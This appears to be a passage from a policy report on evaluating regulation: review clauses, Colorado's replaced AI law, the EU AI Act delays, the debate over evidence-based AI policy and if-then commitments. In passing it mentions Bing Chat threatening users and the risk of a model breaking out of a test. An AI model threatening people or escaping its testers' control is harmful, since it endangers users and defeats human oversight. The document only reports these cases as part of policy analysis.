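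Australia's federal government requires a review when ministers passed a rule without an adequate impact analysis, or when a rule has a large effect on the economy. Its 2016 review of plain tobacco packaging was one of the better ones. An economist used survey data going back to 2001 to estimate that the packaging changes of 2012 had cut the share of Australians who smoke by 0.55 percentage points in under three years, about a quarter of the total fall. She could do this because the data covered the decade before the rule. She couldn't separate the effect of plain packs from that of larger health warnings, which were introduced at the same time.

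American presidents have told agencies to review old rules since the 1970s. A 1980 law also requires agencies to review rules that heavily affect small businesses within ten years. Data on how often agencies do these reviews are incomplete. The Government Accountability Office counted more than 1,300 reviews by nine agencies between 2001 and 2006, but that count doesn't show what share of the rules due for review were reviewed. Sofie Miller of George Washington University examined 22 significant rules that agencies proposed in 2014 and found that none included a plan for reviewing its results.

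A sunset clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the law expires on a set date unless they renew it. In 1976 Colorado became the first American state to pass a general sunset law, which applied mainly to its regulatory agencies. But legislators can renew a law or let it expire without looking at evidence. Congress renewed the expiring parts of the 2001 surveillance law, the Patriot Act, several times, then let three of them lapse in March 2020 because politicians couldn't agree. Companies may also put off complying with a rule they expect to disappear.

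### The Colorado law that never took effect

Colorado rewrote its AI law before it took effect, so there were no results to review. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American law on AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of a "complex compliance regime" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Almost immediately, he, the bill's sponsor and the attorney general signed a letter promising to change it, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

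Attempts at a compromise failed twice in 2025, and legislators delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. On 27 April 2026 a federal magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it and the US Justice Department joined the case, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked* describes. Legislators introduced a replacement four days later, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

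The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Developers must give their customers documentation on a tool's intended uses, training data and known limits. Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool, explain its role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, and offer a way to correct wrong data. They must also offer a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The new law drops the impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

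The Sum & Substance's *Polis immediately signs regulatory-review, artificial-intelligence bills into law* reports that technology companies and even school districts had called the 2024 law too burdensome. They may have been right, but Colorado never tried the law, so nobody can now learn from the state what it would have cost, whether companies would have left, or whether a duty of care reduces discrimination more than a notice does. For the same reason, this is neither theory failure nor implementation failure. When Polis signed the artificial-intelligence bill, he also signed one that makes state departments review their rules every five years.

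Colorado may not learn much from the new law either. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to fix a violation. Those figures measure enforcement, not discrimination, and the reporting requirement ends on 1 January 2030, after only two reports. For the law's first budget year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, which funds less than half of a full-time position.

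Researchers could still do better on their own by comparing small employers in Colorado with small employers in California, if someone starts recording before January whom both groups hire. The two states' rules on automated decisions start on the same day, so neither state as a whole is an unaffected comparison for the other. But Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that California exempts businesses below certain thresholds, including about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado does not, so California's small employers could serve as the comparison group.

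### The EU's amendments

The EU changed its AI Act at the last moment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Its main changes are these:

- Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.
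- AI in machinery moves to the EU's separate machinery law, which must include equivalent requirements by the same date.
- Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures that support it.
- Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the developer has built in adequate safeguards.

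Like the Commission in 2025, legislators justified the delay by citing the cost of complying before technical standards and national authorities were ready. This defence is reasonable, because if the EU had enforced the duties without standards, a disappointing result would have shown only that companies didn't know what to do.

The change to the staff-training duty is harder to defend, because it had applied since February 2025 and could have been evaluated. Legislators cited the experience of companies and data on the compliance burden, but nothing on whether employees understood AI any better. Now that the duty is weaker, nobody can measure what the original would have done over several years.

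The amendments also complicate any later review. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new dates is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and one unit sold in time exempts every later unit of the same model. Companies therefore have a reason to launch early. Evaluators should look for a cluster of launches in the autumn of 2027 and analyze exempt systems separately from covered ones. Otherwise, they may conclude in 2029 that the rules failed when the rules never applied to many of the tools in use.

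The Digital Omnibus delayed some of the AI Act's duties but not the Act's review. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which requires the Commission to report on the whole law by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. By that date, the hiring rules will have been in effect for 20 months instead of three years, and the rules for products for exactly one year. The report must include information on regulators' resources, fines, standards and the number of companies entering the market, but the Act doesn't require it to measure harm.

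The Commission's powers to amend parts of the Act last five years and then renew automatically unless the European Parliament or the member states object, which is close to the opposite of a sunset clause.

### What a review clause should contain

A useful clause settles six things before the rule starts. The example below is for a law on hiring software.

| | Example | Colorado's new law |
|---|---|---|
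| Baseline | Selection rates by race and sex at a random sample of employers, for two years before the law starts | None |
| Named outcome | The gap in selection rates between equally qualified groups | None; reports count enforcement actions |
| Data access | Evaluators can demand records from employers and vendors | Companies keep records for three years, with no access for evaluators |
| Independent evaluator | The state auditor or a university | The attorney general reports on his own enforcement |
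| Date | After 18 months, and again after four years | Yearly from January 2028, ending in 2030 |
| Consequence | Legislators must vote within six months to keep, change or repeal the law | None |

The baseline should include costs as well as discrimination. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado's officials published no figures on what the rules will cost businesses. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the Chamber, because nobody can later check its warnings about the burden without such figures.

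Independent review matters because an agency that reviews a rule it enforces is also judging itself. New York City's consumer department, for example, missed most of the potential violations that the State Comptroller's staff found in the same bias audits. Two reviews are better than one because early effects can fade, as they did with website vendors. But companies' records must last until the second review. A Colorado employer can delete its records of a January 2027 decision in January 2030, a year before a four-year review.

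The hardest part of a review clause to write is the part that sets what happens to the rule afterward. Under a sunset clause, a law can expire because a review found no evidence that it worked, and the companies that dislike it may hold most of the evidence. If the law renews automatically, officials have little reason to look for evidence that it doesn't work. One solution is to make the outcome depend on who caused the gap in evidence, so that the rule continues if companies withheld data and lapses if the government never commissioned the review.

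## How much evidence to ask for before acting

Legislators have to vote on a rule before a review can show that it failed. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he wrote that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties.

People on both sides of the dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" often confuse whether AI causes a harm with whether a particular rule would reduce it. Legislators have good evidence that deepfakes cause harm, for example, but almost none that labels would reduce it.

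### The case for acting on little evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring strong evidence before acting can keep that evidence from becoming available. Companies hold much of the information legislators need, and they publish what suits them. For example, after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, Microsoft patched it but never published an account of what had gone wrong.

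Researchers also learn most about harms that are easy to measure and have already happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and that record made it easier to neglect safety warnings. On their own, nine successful flights are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

Companies also shape the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. In earlier disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies promoted biased science and then said that nobody knew enough to act. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

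The tobacco comparison is a better argument for making companies disclose what they know than for Green's broader conclusion. In 1965 a cancer doctor urged Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence", but the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence, while legislators worried about AI catastrophes have much less evidence to act on.

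Industry doesn't dominate every route by which evidence reaches officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) extracted the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI consultations. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. But the study didn't cover private lobbying or who paid for the research, which worries Casper and colleagues most.

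Legislators also know more than they did in 2024. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites this summer's attacks on Hugging Face and government websites, and a press report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in their experiments. This is good evidence that badly designed tests can hurt outsiders, but it doesn't show which rule would prevent that.

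### Duties that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive and a duty to print nutrition facts is process. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it's a reason to pass a process rule. They propose 15 goals:

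- Governments set up institutes to study AI risks and evaluate systems.
- Developers register their most advanced systems and document their basic features, computing resources, security measures and shutdown procedures.
- Developers assess the risks, have independent outsiders assess them too, explain how they will reduce them, and report on the system's effects after release.
- Developers report serious incidents, and AI-generated content carries labels.
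- Regulators see all the documents and the public sees redacted ones, courts can compare a company's documents with its rivals', and the law protects whistleblowers.

In February 2025 they found nine of these fully in place in the EU and one in the United States. American states have since adopted several, including incident reports.

These duties could change what companies write down. Lawyers advise engineers to be careful about recording a danger, because an opponent can use their emails in court. If the law requires a risk assessment, a company can no longer protect itself by keeping no record.

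Some object that such duties are a burden. Casper and colleagues reply that the leading developers have already promised to do much of what these duties require. Others fear that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information.

Process rules do usually cost less than bans, but they also rest on assumptions about how people will respond. California's incident reports, for example, would have left out the Hugging Face hack. Labels fit poorly among process rules, because they can change what viewers believe about unlabelled pictures as well as help investigators. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) calls for a standard, independently verified system for tracking AI harms,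 which would reduce the reliance on companies' own accounts.

### The case for a higher bar

In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues criticise, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence about risks before adopting "highly committal" policy. They want to know the marginal risk, which is the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. If a criminal can find the same instructions online, restricting a model burdens its users and prevents little harm.

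Casper and colleagues call the article's milestones too vague to be workable and note that five of its authors had company ties that it didn't disclose. But Bommasani's position leaves room for action. By 2025 much the same group had acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used uncertainty to delay action, and wanted policy to generate evidence as well as rest on it. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, track harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. They also wanted governments to use evidence to decide where to intervene. For example, checks on companies that sell biological materials would also work against an attacker who doesn't use AI.

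*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) takes a similar position but accepts a broader range of evidence, including simulations and historical comparisons. For example, people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode. The report recommends disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. Three months later, Newsom signed SB 53, which put parts of these recommendations into law.

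Dickinson asks for even more evidence, because he expects a poorly founded rule to do lasting damage. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping a rule and the means to do it, so the rule may end up protecting them from smaller rivals. Updating rules is so slow and legally risky that agencies leave outdated ones in place. The tobacco case partly supports his view, since weaker federal regulation overrode stronger state efforts. A weak national AI law could likewise override state laws.

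Relying on existing law also causes problems. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares it to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline. Each patch to laws written for other industries makes the next one harder, until somebody has to rewrite the underlying law.

### Where the sides really disagree

Casper's and Bommasani's groups both want most of the same evidence-gathering duties. They differ more over rules that would stop a company from doing something, and much of that disagreement depends on how harmful they think delay would be. If harm builds up slowly and courts can compensate the victims, waiting a year allows roughly a year's worth of harm, but nobody can make up for a delay that allows a catastrophe.

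People who disagree about how much evidence to require before acting also disagree about whether governments can undo a bad rule. So far, AI laws have been easy to weaken. Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems. This is evidence against the fear that early rules become permanent. But neither government based its change on measured effects of the rule, so governments may drop rules that work as easily as rules that don't.

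Somebody has to bear the risk while the evidence is inconclusive. If policymakers require strong evidence before acting, the public bears it until someone proves harm. A precautionary rule instead makes the company bear the cost until it can show that its product is safe, as drug makers must before they can sell a medicine. More research can reduce the uncertainty, but it can't settle who should lose out in the meantime.

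### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that early on, when a technology is still easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, he argued, control is slow and expensive.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recounts that researchers were warning about weak computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 a student's program, meant only to count the machines connected to the internet, spread to 5 to 10% of them within a day. The internet kept its basic design and many of its weaknesses.

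*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge didn't think the dilemma was insurmountable. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he advised governments to keep several options open, move in small steps and prefer decisions that are cheap to correct. Where nobody knows what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs. For AI law, this favours a reporting duty, which a legislature can easily drop, over a licensing system, which gives licence holders a reason to defend it.

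The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that governments have managed risks better when the way a technology causes harm is familiar, when operators can build precautions into the system, as in aviation, or when the danger comes from research rather than products already in use. They have done worse when harm depends on how people behave or when the technology is diffuse and loosely defined.

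A model breaking out of a test is one of the easier AI risks to control, because it happens during research at a few companies. Harm from companion chatbots is harder to control because it depends on how millions of people use them. Legislators therefore have less reason to wait for evidence before regulating tests than before regulating companion chatbots.

### Commitments triggered by evidence

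One way around the dilemma is to agree on the response before the evidence arrives. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains that a company or regulator names a dangerous ability, called a tripwire, and the safeguards that must be in place if a model has it. In his example, the tripwire is the ability to guide a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A company with such a model would have to prevent users from getting this advice and terrorists from stealing the model. Otherwise, it wouldn't be allowed to deploy or even store the model.

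People who expect the danger soon and people who expect it never can both accept a tripwire policy, because nobody has to do much beyond testing until a model reaches the tripwire. A commentary in Transformer judges calls for evidence-based policy by the same idea, arguing that people who sincerely want evidence should be willing to name the evidence that would make them act.

Anthropic adopted commitments of this kind in 2023, and they partly worked. Anthropic (2026) reports that the commitments pushed the company to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar frameworks. But Anthropic also found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold.

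Companies check AI models for dangerous abilities with quick tests that are easier than the dangerous task itself, so a model that fails them is probably safe, but a model that passes may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards despite this uncertainty.

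*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that a company also has a reason not to admit it has reached a threshold, because doing so brings expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company may abandon a promise, too, when it expects rivals to press ahead, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

A law could avoid some of these problems by binding every developer and having independent evaluators decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes moving from transparency to independent evaluation and then to government power to block dangerous deployments. The law would also have to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. It could require the safeguards unless the developer shows that its model is below the threshold, a rule Anthropic followed voluntarily.

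### Act, wait, or act and review

Suppose a rule costs 40 a year. There is a 60% chance that it works and prevents 100 of harm a year, a net gain of 60. Otherwise it backfires and adds 20 of harm, a net loss of 60. On average the rule is worth

0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 60 = 12

a year, so passing it is better than never acting. But suppose legislators could wait a year, learn whether it would work, and adopt it only if it does. They would gain nothing in the first year and an average of 0.6 × 60 = 36 in each later year. Over *T* years, waiting beats a permanent rule when

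36(*T* − 1) > 12*T*

or when *T* is more than 1.5 years. Legislators could also pass the rule now, review it after a year and repeal it if it fails. That gains 12 in the first year and 36 in each later year, so it always beats waiting by 12.

| Choice | First year | Each later year | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| Wait, then adopt if it works | 0 | 36 | 324 |
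| Adopt, review, repeal if it fails | 12 | 36 | 336 |

This assumes that legislators learn as much from a year of waiting as from a year with the rule in force. If they learn nothing by waiting, they only postpone the reviewed rule, at a cost of 36. Waiting is better if they learn nothing from the rule's first year, perhaps because nobody collected figures beforehand, since the reviewed rule is then worth no more than a permanent one.

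The case for acting first also assumes that legislators will repeal a rule that fails. A failed rule that survives its review loses another 540 over ten years. With a 40% chance that the rule fails, acting first is better than waiting only if the chance of repeal is at least 94%. But legislators who wait may never adopt a rule that would work. If the chance that they adopt one is only 80%, acting first is better as long as the chance of repeal is at least about 64%. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether a legislature finds it harder to repeal a bad law or to pass a good one.

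In the same example, with a reliable review, acting now beats waiting if the rule has a better than 50% chance of working. A permanent rule needs about a 91% chance to beat waiting over ten years. If a successful rule would prevent 1,000 of harm a year instead of 100, acting with a review is worthwhile even with a 6% chance of success.

Neither a pilot nor a one-year review is likely to show whether a rule prevents a rare catastrophe. Legislators would have to keep the costs of such a rule low enough that it is worth having even if the evidence stays unclear for years.
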